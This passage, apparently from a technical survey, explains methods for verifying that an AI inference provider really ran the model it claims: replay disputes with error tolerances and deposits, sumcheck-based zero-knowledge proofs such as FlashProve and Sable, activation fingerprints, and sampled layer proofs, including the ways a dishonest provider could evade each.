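where u is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 0.00000006 in FP32. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is 0.024. This assumes that every rounding error pushes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel out, and the error stays below about 0.0015 more than 99.9% of the time.

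Measured errors were smaller than the theoretical limits, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for language models. The researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and recorded how much each operation's results differed between GPUs. They then tripled the largest differences to set a tolerance with some margin. The tolerance limits the whole spread of errors in an operation's output, so a provider can't make every value as inaccurate as the worst one in an honest run.

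In a dispute, the provider divides the model's operations into consecutive groups. The challenger re-runs them and identifies the first group whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this within that group until one operation remains. With two groups per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. For BERT-large, an older language model, using twelve groups per round reduced the number of rounds to about three.

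The last operation gets one of two checks. If the provider's result is outside the theoretical limit, a calculation proves it wrong. If it is inside that limit but outside the measured tolerance, a committee repeats the operation and votes, and the outcome is reliable only if most members are honest. Both checks take little compute because they involve only one operation.

To test the tolerances, the researchers simulated a dishonest provider that knew all of them. They added small errors throughout the model and used an optimization program to steer its next prediction toward another token. The attack never succeeded under the measured tolerances, even when these were made three times looser. When only the cancelling version of the theoretical limit applied, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, and with the worst-case version in up to 12.6%. The measured tolerances raised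 no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. These results are encouraging, but a better attack might succeed more often, and the tests used FP32 instead of a coarser 16-bit format.

Two machines that both run the model correctly can stay within the tolerance at every operation and still choose different tokens when the top two logits are nearly tied. *TAO* suggests that the parties agree on a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. This settles most cases, but one machine could still count two logits as tied when the other doesn't.

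### How large a deposit has to be

Catching a cheat discourages cheating only if it costs the provider something. Suppose that using a cheaper model saves the provider an amount s on one request, and that it loses a deposit D if someone catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating then brings an expected gain of s − pD. Honest providers also run a small risk e of losing the deposit by mistake, so honesty has an expected cost of eD. Honesty is the better choice if

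D > s / (p − e).

If cheating saves a provider one cent, the chance of getting caught is 5% and honest answers are never penalized, the deposit must exceed 20 cents to deter cheating. If 1% of honest answers are wrongly penalized, it must exceed 25 cents. If honest answers are penalized as often as dishonest ones, no deposit works, because an honest provider is as likely to lose it as a dishonest one. A statistical test that flags 1% of honest batches is therefore a poor basis for taking deposits unless someone confirms each alarm with a stricter check.

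The probability p is the share of answers that someone checks, multiplied by the chance that a check exposes a false answer. *TAO* gives the example of checking just over 5% of answers with a method that misses one false answer in a thousand, so p is 5%.

One deposit usually has to cover many requests. If the provider can answer K of them before the first penalty and cheats on all of them, it saves Ks and gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Leaving mistakes aside, the deposit must then exceed

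Ks / (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ).

For a thousand requests and the same figures as before, this comes to $10, fifty times the amount for a single request.

These sums are small because the provider is only saving on computation. It may have much more to gain from a particular answer. For example, Eigen Labs proposes using EigenAI to decide the outcome of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Suppose a false ruling would earn the provider G, which it loses if the committee corrects the ruling. Cheating then earns (1 − p)G − pD on average, so the deposit D must exceed G(1 − p)/p to deter it. If G is $100,000 and the chance p of getting caught is 5%, the deposit must exceed $1.9 million. A market with that much at stake should have every ruling checked, not just a sample.

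### Who does the checking

All these systems need an honest party to check the answers. Watchers who are paid only for catching cheats earn nothing when the provider is honest. Suppose re-running a request costs a watcher two cents, and catching a false answer earns it a $10 share of the seized deposit. Checking is then profitable only if more than one answer in 500 is false. Below that rate, watchers lose money and stop checking, so the provider can cheat occasionally with little risk.

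Paying people to check even when they find nothing solves this problem. *TAO* combines voluntary challenges with random audits funded by user fees. EigenAI has "light audits", in which a small random group of verifiers repeats a request. The group can't take the provider's deposit, but anyone can start a formal challenge after it finds a mismatch. In *TAO*, challengers must also put down a deposit, which they lose if the provider was honest. This discourages frivolous challenges, though it may also deter someone who is only fairly sure that the provider cheated.

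The watcher needs the input as well as the model. In a reply to Conway and Yao's post, a reader described an attack in which a provider publishes a false result with only a hash of the input, and keeps the input secret until the challenge window closes. Nobody can then repeat the computation to challenge the result. Conway and Yao agreed that opML's guarantee depends on everyone having access to the input and the model. EigenAI requires providers to publish the encrypted request and answer at the start of the window, and verifiers decrypt them only inside protected hardware.

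The window also has to be long enough for a watcher to fetch the data, load the model and run it. Conway and Yao expect less than ten minutes to be enough for machine learning, compared with the seven days typical of similar systems for blockchain payments. The dispute can continue after the window closes. But even ten minutes is a long time for many uses. Someone chatting with a model reads the answer at once, and a trading program that waits may miss the trade. If the program acts immediately on a false answer, taking the provider's deposit doesn't reverse the trade. EigenAI's design gives part of the deposit to the challenger and the verifiers, and burns the rest or returns it to a common treasury, so a customer gets compensation only by raising the challenge.

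Having several verifiers helps only if they are independent. Arun and colleagues point out that providers in the same data center could collude or suffer the same fault. An independent verifier also needs the model's weights. Any competitor or university with enough GPUs could check an open model, but often only the provider holds the weights of a closed one. The provider can then use replay to find its own bugs, but not to convince a customer.

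## Cryptographic proofs of a whole inference

Customers of a closed model can't rerun it, but the provider can send them a proof with each answer. An ordinary computer can check the proof in seconds, without a GPU or the weights. The provider turns its calculation into equations, and the verifier tests them at random points, where a false equation almost always fails.

### Why a random test works

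Freivalds's test for a matrix product, A(Br) = Cr, is the simplest example. Suppose C is wrong, and let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. At least one entry of D isn't zero, say the one in row i and column k. The test misses the mistake only if every row of D multiplied by r gives zero, including row i:

Dᵢ₁r₁ + … + Dᵢₖrₖ + … + Dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

If every entry of r except rₖ is fixed, only one value of rₖ can make the sum zero, because Dᵢₖ isn't zero. The verifier therefore misses the mistake with probability at most 1/2 if it picks rₖ from two values, and at most 1/p if it picks from p values.

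The verifier can get exactly p values by calculating modulo a prime p. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Division works too, except by zero. With a prime near two billion, one random vector gives about as strong a check as 31 random vectors of zeros and ones.

Freivalds's verifier still has to read all three matrices. In a language model, B may be a matrix of secret weights, and A and C are large intermediate values. The sumcheck protocol, which Lance Fortnow and three other computer scientists published in 1992, reduces the product to a claim about one number from each matrix.

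### Sumcheck on a 2 × 2 product

Let p be 101, and suppose the provider claims that C = AB for these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

The protocol repeatedly blends two numbers into one. Blending u and v with a number r gives (1 − r)u + rv, which is u if r is 0 and v if r is 1.

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, 3 for the rows and 5 for the columns. Blending the two rows of C with 3 gives (91, 106), and blending those two numbers with 5 gives −4·91 + 5·106 = 166. Modulo 101, this is 65.
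2. The same blends turn the rows of A into (7, 8) and the columns of B into (10, 12). If C is right, 7·10 + 8·12 must also be 65 modulo 101. The provider blends 7 with 8 and 10 with 12, using an unknown X, and sends the product g(X) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 2X² + 24X + 70.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) is 65. It is, because 70 + 96 = 166.
4. The verifier picks another random number, 6, and calculates g(6) = 286, which is 84 modulo 101.
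5. The verifier now needs only one number from each of A and B. Blending A with 3 and 6 gives 13, and blending B with 6 and 5 gives 22. Since 13 × 22 = 286, the verifier accepts.

Suppose the provider instead claims that the last entry of C is 51. Step 1 then gives 80, so the correct polynomial fails in step 3. The provider could send 2X² + 39X + 70, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 80. But at 6 it gives 73 instead of 84, so the verifier rejects it. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a false one passes the check with probability at most 2/101. The wrong entry could also cancel out in step 1, again with probability at most 2/101.

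The provider must send the polynomial before it learns the number in step 4. If it knew the number would be 6, it could send 2X² + 41X + 69. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 80, and its value at 6 is 84, so it would pass every test.

A larger matrix product takes more rounds. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so matrices with 4,096 rows and columns need 12 rounds, with one short polynomial in each. Practical systems also choose their random numbers from a much larger set. For sumcheck, *Sable* uses a set of about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes a false claim extremely unlikely to pass by chance.

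In a model, the 22 in step 5 is a claim about the weights, which the provider can prove from its commitment. The 13 is a claim about the layer's input. The previous layer produced that input, so the claim becomes the starting point for checking that layer, as 65 was here. The proof works backward from the answer to the prompt, and the verifier never has to read the matrices in between.

### Rounding and softmax

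Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a model also rounds numbers and calculates exponentials. For these steps, the provider uses a lookup argument to show that its result appears in a fixed table.

To round 1,003 ÷ 16 to the nearest whole number, the provider supplies the answer 63. The proof calculates 1,003 + 8 − 16·63 = 3 and looks the result up in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. Only 63 passes, because an answer of 62 would give 19 and an answer of 64 would give −13, and neither is in the table.

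Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Sable* subtracts each score from the highest score in its row and looks up the difference x in a table of 1,024·exp(−cx), rounded to whole numbers, for a constant c. The table has no negative x, so the provider can't claim a maximum that is too low. Another lookup shows that the claimed maximum is the score of a real position, so it can't be too high. A table of reciprocals then replaces the division by the total.

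A proof for 4,096 tokens needs about 108 billion lookups, far too many to check one at a time. A method named LogUp combines them. Suppose the provider looks up 2, 2 and 5 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. It states how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests the following equation at a random Z:

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5).

The left side has a fraction for each lookup, and the right side may have fractions only for entries in the table. If 9 is not in the table, looking it up would add 1/(Z − 9) to the left, and no counts on the right could match that except at a few values of Z. A chain of sumchecks proves that the provider added the fractions correctly.

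This test fails to detect a provider that looks up 9 exactly p times, because the left side then gains p/(Z − 9), which is zero modulo p. For a text of 16,384 tokens, *Sable* makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times its prime. It therefore divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰, about a billion, and keeps separate counts for each group.

### Why values must not wrap around

In the 2 × 2 example, the provider could claim that the last entry of C is 151, and every test would pass, because 151 and 50 are the same modulo 101. A proof about a model therefore has to show that the model's numbers stay within a range where no two different values are the same under the modulus.

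*Sable* does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.13 billion, which is not far above some of the values in the calculation. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, and the total in a softmax can reach 2³⁰. The paper works out a limit for each equation, and the proof uses lookups to enforce it. For example, one step multiplies a sum of squares by a power of two. If the sum is 130,050 and the multiplier is 16,384, the product is 2,130,739,200, which exceeds the prime by 32,767. Without a limit on the sum, a dishonest provider could continue the calculation with 32,767 instead of the true product.

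A larger prime accommodates larger values but makes the arithmetic slower. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime. zkLLM, an earlier proof system, used a prime of about 255 bits, which is large enough for any value inside the model.

### Proving a value from a commitment

At the end of the example, the verifier needed to know that blending B with 6 and 5 gives 22. A Merkle tree can prove that 7 is an entry of B, but 22 isn't an entry, and calculating it requires every entry of B. A polynomial commitment lets the provider prove a blended value of data it has committed to.

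*Sable* builds its polynomial commitment from hashes and an error-correcting code. The provider treats a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at 2n points, and builds a Merkle tree from the results. Two different lists give the same result at fewer than n of these points, so changing even one number in the list changes more than half of the results.

To prove a blended value, the provider folds the list. It blends the numbers in even positions with those in odd positions, which halves the list, and repeats this until only a few numbers remain. It also commits to intermediate lists. The verifier then picks 153 random positions and checks that the folds are consistent there. If the provider cheated, each check has a chance of at most about 0.72 of missing it, so the chance that all 153 miss it is at most about 2⁻⁷³. Before learning the positions, the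 provider also has to solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hash calculations. Each attempt at cheating therefore takes about a billion times as much computation, and the paper's error figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ includes this.

Most of the data stays with the provider. For a text of 4,096 tokens, *Sable* commits to 117 billion numbers, which would take up about 470 gigabytes at four bytes each, but the proof is 141 megabytes.

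### Removing the conversation

In the example, the provider and the verifier take turns. A real proof of this kind for 4,096 tokens would need about half a million random numbers from the verifier. The record of such an exchange also wouldn't convince anyone else, because the verifier could have told the provider the numbers in advance.

In the 1980s, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a method that removes the exchange. The provider calculates each random number itself by hashing the claim and everything it has sent so far. In the example, the number in step 4 would come from a hash that includes the polynomial. If the provider changes the polynomial to suit the number 6, the hash changes and the number is probably no longer 6. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check, even years later.

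The provider can now make as many attempts as it likes in private. With a prime of 101 and a 2% chance per attempt, it would need about 50 to succeed. This is why proof systems aim for error probabilities far smaller than a live exchange would require.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM, published in 2024, combined sumcheck with lookups and a special method for attention. It could prove an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Its commitments used elliptic curves, which allow much shorter proofs than hashes do. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, say that zkLLM covered only parts of the calculation, such as softmax.

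DeepProve, their own system, covers every token of an answer. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Their test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the work of proving grows with the number of parameters used per token, not the total. FlashProve also loads the weights one layer at a time, so it can run on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

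FlashProve takes nearly four minutes to prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, or about 110 tokens a second. It proves a single request of that length in about a minute, at 17 tokens a second. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

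Even so, proving takes far more computation than answering. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving with vLLM, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. If the provider proved only one request in a hundred, it would use up to about twice its usual GPU time.

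Before it can prove anything, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. Each customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once. Each commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests, so a service that proved a million requests a day would need a new commitment roughly every 16 days.

### What FlashProve and Sable each prove

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. It shows that the claimed token is the committed model's most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Proving a 500-token answer this way would take 500 proofs of about 19 megabytes each, or more than nine gigabytes in total. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser rule than greedy decoding. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. The default setting proves much less than Constantin's claim that each reply comes with a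 proof that the committed weights produced it.

A proof in *Sable*, also from November 2026, covers the whole answer. The table compares the two systems, using the Qwen2.5-32B model for *Sable*.

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion per token | 32 billion parameters, all used for every token |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
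| Speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 | About 44 tokens a second for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 to 94 times | About 90 times |
| What a proof covers | One greedy token by default | Every token, sampling and the stopping rule |
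| Secret weights | Stay hidden | Leak after about 20,000 proofs |
| Uses of one commitment | About 16 million requests | Unlimited |

*Sable* puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, with the GPU rented at $2.50 an hour. Longer texts take more time per token to prove because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. One text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, while four texts of 4,096 tokens proved together take 253 seconds. But a combined proof reveals something about every text in it, so the provider can't combine requests from different customers without exposing their prompts.

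Neither system can yet hide the weights while proving complete answers. Hiding the weights in *Sable* may require little extra work, though. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to proof systems of the same general type and increases the prover's work by only about 3%. *Sable* plans to shrink its proofs separately, using a second proof that the verifier accepted the first. The paper includes part of this second system, but much of it remains to be built.

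### The integer model is a different model

Like *Sable*, FlashProve proves only what an integer version of the model produces. It starts from a copy of Llama 4 Maverick that someone else had compressed to 4 bits. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B in *Sable* had the 86.3% agreement mentioned earlier. If each position agreed independently at that rate, greedy answers from the two versions would have about a 5% chance of matching for 20 tokens. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of this increase came from storing attention's queries and keys as 8-bit numbers.

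The integer versions are probably better in use than these figures suggest. Many disagreements occur where several words would do equally well, and choosing "big" instead of "large" won't make a right answer wrong. This may explain why the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. For these models, *Sable* also divided the available precision better between queries and keys, which removed 53% of the perplexity gap for one model and 23% for the other without adding work to the proof. FlashProve's developers ran no tests of knowledge or mathematics, so it is harder to tell what a customer would lose by using its integer version.

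A provider that wants to prove its answers with *Sable* has to serve the integer version to its customers. For a 4,096-token prompt and a short answer, the integer version took 1.86 seconds, compared with about 1.1 seconds for an 8-bit floating-point version in SGLang. Customers therefore get slightly different and somewhat slower answers even if they never ask for a proof.

### How a false proof can pass

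The error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ holds only if the equations describe the model completely. If the developers leave out an equation, every honest proof still passes, so ordinary tests won't reveal the gap, and someone has to try to forge a proof to find it.

*Sable* had such a gap during development. In some steps the model multiplies a number by a power of two, and the result must stay between about −8.4 million and 8.4 million. A much larger result can wrap around the prime and land back inside this range. The honest program stops when a result is too large, but a dishonest provider could have continued with the wrapped number. An automated search found numbers for which this worked. An extra limit now closes the gap, and a test confirms that the verifier rejects the forgeries.

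The Fiat–Shamir step has a weakness. Security proofs usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov (2025) used this to attack a widely studied proof system based on sumcheck. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a computation for which a false result has a valid proof. The computation includes the hash function, so it can calculate the "random" numbers in advance. They could also rewrite an ordinary computation so that it gave the same results but allowed proofs of false results.

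The attack requires the attacker to choose how the computation is written. In *Sable*, a public value fixes the computation, and anyone can recalculate that value for an open model. Running the model also doesn't require calculating a hash. The planned second proof would have to include the hash function, because checking the first proof involves a lot of hashing. That alone doesn't make an attack possible, as long as the computation stays fixed and public. But a customer should never accept a rewritten computation from the provider just because it gives the same results in tests.

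A proof can also be valid for a program that has a bug. The security company Trail of Bits reported on flaws in proved programs in April 2026. In inference, if the table of exponentials had a wrong entry, every proof would confirm the wrong calculation. *Sable* guards against rounding mistakes in several of its tables by recalculating to 60 digits any entry close to a rounding boundary.

### What the Lean proofs cover

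FlashProve's developers wrote its main security arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theorems state that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Constantin says that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and that the team wanted machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

The release includes two verifiers. Lean guarantees that the slower one accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The faster one, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, but a forgery designed to exploit a bug in the C++ program might not resemble any of the tests. For an important answer, a customer could run the slower verifier as well.

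Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement matches its intended meaning. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. People still have to read the Lean statements, and the release includes an interactive tool to help them. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, used Claude to write VEIL's main theorems in Lean. He found strong evidence that they follow from the stated assumptions, but he doesn't consider this a substitute for thorough peer review.

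The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there can't weaken soundness, because a sound verifier has to reject false claims from any program, including one an attacker wrote. But secrecy depends on the provider's program working correctly. If a bug made it reuse the random values that hide the weights, every proof could pass both verifiers while revealing the weights.

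## Committing to intermediate values and checking a random part

FlashProve and *Sable* take roughly 70 to 95 times the computation of an ordinary answer because they prove every step. Checking only part of the work should take less. The provider records the intermediate values between the prompt and the answer, called the trace, and commits to them. A random draw then picks a few places in the trace, and the provider has to show that its calculation is correct there.

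### Activation fingerprints

If the verifier has the weights, the provider can send a short summary of its trace with the answer. For each token, the last hidden layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The TOPLOC method records the 128 largest activations and their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass, and checks that the resulting activations are close to the recorded ones.

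The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about four kilobytes for a 500-token answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests and raised no false alarms. But the method uses one threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues report that this threshold misses smaller changes such as quantization.

Activation-DiFR makes a fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. Each of these depends on all the original numbers, so a small error spread across the whole layer still shows up. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, while Token-DiFR, which compares only the chosen tokens, needed up to 300. Activation-DiFR also matched the detection rates of earlier fingerprints with 25 to 75% less data.

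The developers of INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, used TOPLOC to check answers that untrusted computers generated for its training. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking a batch of answers was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The verifier could save more time by checking only random batches. The computers' operators didn't know which batches it would check, and they earned rewards for valid work and faced penalties for invalid work.

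A matching fingerprint shows that the model produces these activations from this text, but not that the model chose the text. Suppose a provider writes "Stay at the sponsor's hotel" itself, runs the advertised model over that sentence, and sends the resulting activations. The verifier's copy will produce the same activations, so the fingerprint matches. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of match a proof of "reconstructability". A provider can save money this way, because a cheaper model can write the answer and the advertised model then needs only a fast prefill pass. A verifier therefore also has to check how the provider chose the tokens, for example with a shared seed. INTELLECT-2's verifiers ran a separate check on sampling.

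### Why the commitment has to come first

A verifier who can't run the whole model can still check a piece of it. Most of these schemes have the same four steps:

1. The provider runs the model, builds a Merkle tree from the trace, and sends the root with the answer.
2. A random number, the challenge, determines which parts of the trace to check.
3. The provider reveals the values going into and out of those parts, or proves facts about them, and shows that they match the root.
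4. The verifier checks that each output follows from its input and the committed weights.

Suppose the calculation has 100 parts, and the provider knows in advance that the challenge will pick part 37. It can make up an input for part 37, calculate that part correctly, fill the rest of the trace with nonsense, and still pass the check. If the provider has to commit to the trace before it learns the number, it can't tell which part to get right.

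Even with the right order, a small error in a plain trace is hard to find with random checks. If one part in 100 is wrong, checking one random part finds the error 1% of the time, however rigorous the check. *Sable* uses an error-correcting code to spread one wrong number over more than half of the committed data, so checking 153 random positions almost always finds it. A plain trace has no such code, as Lim and Yong point out.

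### Following a random path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a check that takes milliseconds. It treats the model as a network of neurons, in which each neuron's value is

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are weights, and φ is a fixed function. After the provider has committed to all these values, the verifier picks a random output neuron and recalculates its value from its inputs. It then moves to one of those inputs at random, recalculates that, and continues back to the prompt.

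The check follows a path through the network because a path always includes the later layers, where different models tend to mainly differ, and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change. The researchers first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the network, but a check in an early layer would often miss a substitution.

The method assumes that two models with substantially different outputs also have substantially different traces, a property called trace separation. Let ε₁ be the probability that this assumption fails for a given pair of models and prompt, and let ε₂ be the probability that a random path misses a substantial difference between traces. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the verifier then accepts a substitute model's output with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂, which is 2% if each is 1%. The theorem covers a provider that runs a different model and commits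 to that model's real trace, but not one that invents a trace.

To test the assumption, the researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts. The two models' weights are similar, but their traces differed in every block of layers, by an average of about 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last. The researchers calculated these differences by comparing the correct model's values with values recalculated from the other model's trace. A verifier doesn't have the correct values and can only check whether the committed ones agree with each other. The experiment therefore supports the assumption about traces better than it supports the path test.

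For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The path proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and it reveals some of the weights and activations.

### When the assumption fails

A lightly compressed copy of a model may give nearly the same outputs as the original. In that case, trace separation guarantees nothing, and the two models' traces may differ by no more than ordinary rounding errors.

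A provider that invents its trace is a more serious problem. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces for the chat model by adjusting made-up values until they produced a chosen output. None of about 3.5 million random paths came close to the correct values. They acknowledge that their method can miss small changes, because if a provider alters one neuron in a layer of N, a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/N.

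Altering one value can be enough to change a language model's answer. The provider could run the correct model, then raise the logit of one token so that the answer names the sponsor's hotel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random path would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at the altered logit. The verifier could prevent this by always checking the logit of the chosen token, but the provider could instead alter a value one layer earlier. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 2,800 random paths for a 50% chance of hitting one altered neuron. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total more than nine gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

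Another approach, described in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), is to rank a model's layers by how much they affect the output and check the highest-ranked ones. The commitments keep the trace in its natural grid of layers and positions instead of flattening it into a list, which makes the mathematics faster. For LLaMA2, the scheme adds 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification takes 0.12% of the time of an inference. The scheme was up to 48% better than the best earlier method at detecting attacks designed to evade it. The chance of accepting a wrong answer still depends on how the verifier chooses the layers. If the provider can calculate the same ranking, it knows which layers the verifier is likely to skip.

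### Three parts out of 161

Lim and Yong's system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP), applies cryptographic proofs to a random sample of the model's parts. It proves each sampled part with the sumcheck protocol, so the verifier doesn't need the weights. The prototype's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they can reveal some information about the weights.

For Llama-2-70B, SLP divides the calculation into 163 parts and commits to the values at every boundary. It always proves the first part, which takes in the prompt, and the last, which produces the answer. In Lim and Yong's test, it also proved three of the 161 parts in between.

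If one of the 161 is wrong, the chance of drawing it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Over k separate audits of the same kind of cheating, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (158/161)ᵏ.

The cumulative chance of detection reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. For a customer who cares about one particular answer, the chance is only 1.9%. By the earlier rule for deposits, a provider checked this way on every request must stand to lose at least 54 times what it gains from cheating.

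One wrong part can be enough to change an answer. The provider can run the model correctly almost to the end, replace the values that enter the last part with ones that lead to the sponsor's hotel, and calculate the last part correctly from there. Only the part just before the replacement is wrong. Sampling is much more likely to detect widespread cheating. If 80 of the 161 parts are wrong, three draws find at least one of them 87.5% of the time. If the provider ran a different model throughout, any draw should expose it.

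With the smaller model TinyLlama, proving seven of the 47 parts took 277 seconds, 22% of the time for all 47. Five of the seven were drawn at random from 45 candidates, so the chance of finding a single wrong part among those candidates was 11%. With roughly the same total proving time, the provider could instead fully prove 22% of its answers, chosen at random after it had sent them, which would catch the same small alteration twice as often. Sampling parts of every answer is better when the provider cheats on only a few requests but gets much of the calculation wrong in each.

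Several requests can share a proof, because most of the work depends on the weights and not on the length of the text. Lim and Yong proved twelve short TinyLlama requests together in 182 seconds, and estimated that proving them separately would take 1,188 seconds. But all twelve share one random draw, so they count as only one audit in the formula.

The test with Llama-2-70B is far from a usable service. The text could have at most eight tokens, and computing its integer trace on ordinary processors took 13.5 hours. Committing to the trace and proving five parts of it took another 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

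### Retrying until the sample misses

Letting the provider make the challenge itself by hashing its commitment, as the Fiat–Shamir method does in full proofs, would be convenient but unsafe here, because the provider can keep changing the commitment until it gets a challenge it can pass. When the challenge picks three parts out of 161, almost every attempt succeeds, whereas in a full proof the chance is so small that retrying is hopeless.

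Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, a small model with 25 parts to draw from. They replaced the values at one boundary with false ones, which made the parts on both sides wrong. Whenever the hash picked either of these parts, they changed the false values, committed to them again and calculated a new hash. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop because it didn't require rerunning the model. They repeated the attack 200 times for each sample size.

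| Parts drawn | Chance of detection in one attempt | Average attempts needed | Most attempts needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.11 | 3 | 14 ms |
| 3 | 23% | 1.35 | 5 | 17 ms |
| 5 | 37% | 1.64 | 6 | 21 ms |
| 10 | 65% | 3.00 | 16 | 38 ms |

A larger sample doesn't help much. Even if each attempt had a 99.9% chance of being detected, the provider would need about 1,000 attempts, which would take 12.5 seconds at this speed. With the Llama-2-70B settings, it would need only 1.04 attempts on average to escape detection with two wrong parts.

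The remedy is to have the random challenge come from outside the provider. A recording service first accepts one set of commitments for the request and its answer. After that, the auditor sends a fresh random number, or the parties use one from a public beacon, which publishes random numbers at fixed times. The provider then gets only one attempt, and the sampling formula gives its chance of escaping detection.

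The service must accept only one set of commitments per request. Otherwise, a provider could register a thousand sets before the beacon publishes its number, then use whichever one passes the check. The parties must also agree in advance on which beacon number to use, and a retry must count as the same request. The provider can still refuse to finish the proof if the challenge would expose cheating, so the service needs a rule for missed deadlines. Anyone who checks the proof later also needs evidence that the provider committed before the challenge appeared.

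SLP's software accepts an outside challenge, but Lim and Yong haven't built the recording service. They ran their performance tests with the hashed challenge that their attack defeats.

### Checking the server's own arithmetic

Like *Sable* and FlashProve, SLP proves the answer of an integer version of the model. Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, instead checks the floating-point calculation that the server performed. While the model answers a request, added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. The provider commits to these records after the answer is complete. A random draw then selects operations to check, with a higher chance of selecting those that require more computation.

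For each selected operation, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the recorded output is close enough to the result recalculated from the recorded inputs. The allowed error depends on the operation and the number format. For example, if the exact result is 3 and the server stores it in BF16, rounding can change it by up to one part in 256. The allowed error is then about 0.012, plus a little for the additions inside the operation, so a recorded value of 3.01 passes and 3.05 fails. The allowed error can't be a fixed percentage of the result, because when large numbers nearly cancel, even an honest server's rounding error can be larger than the result.

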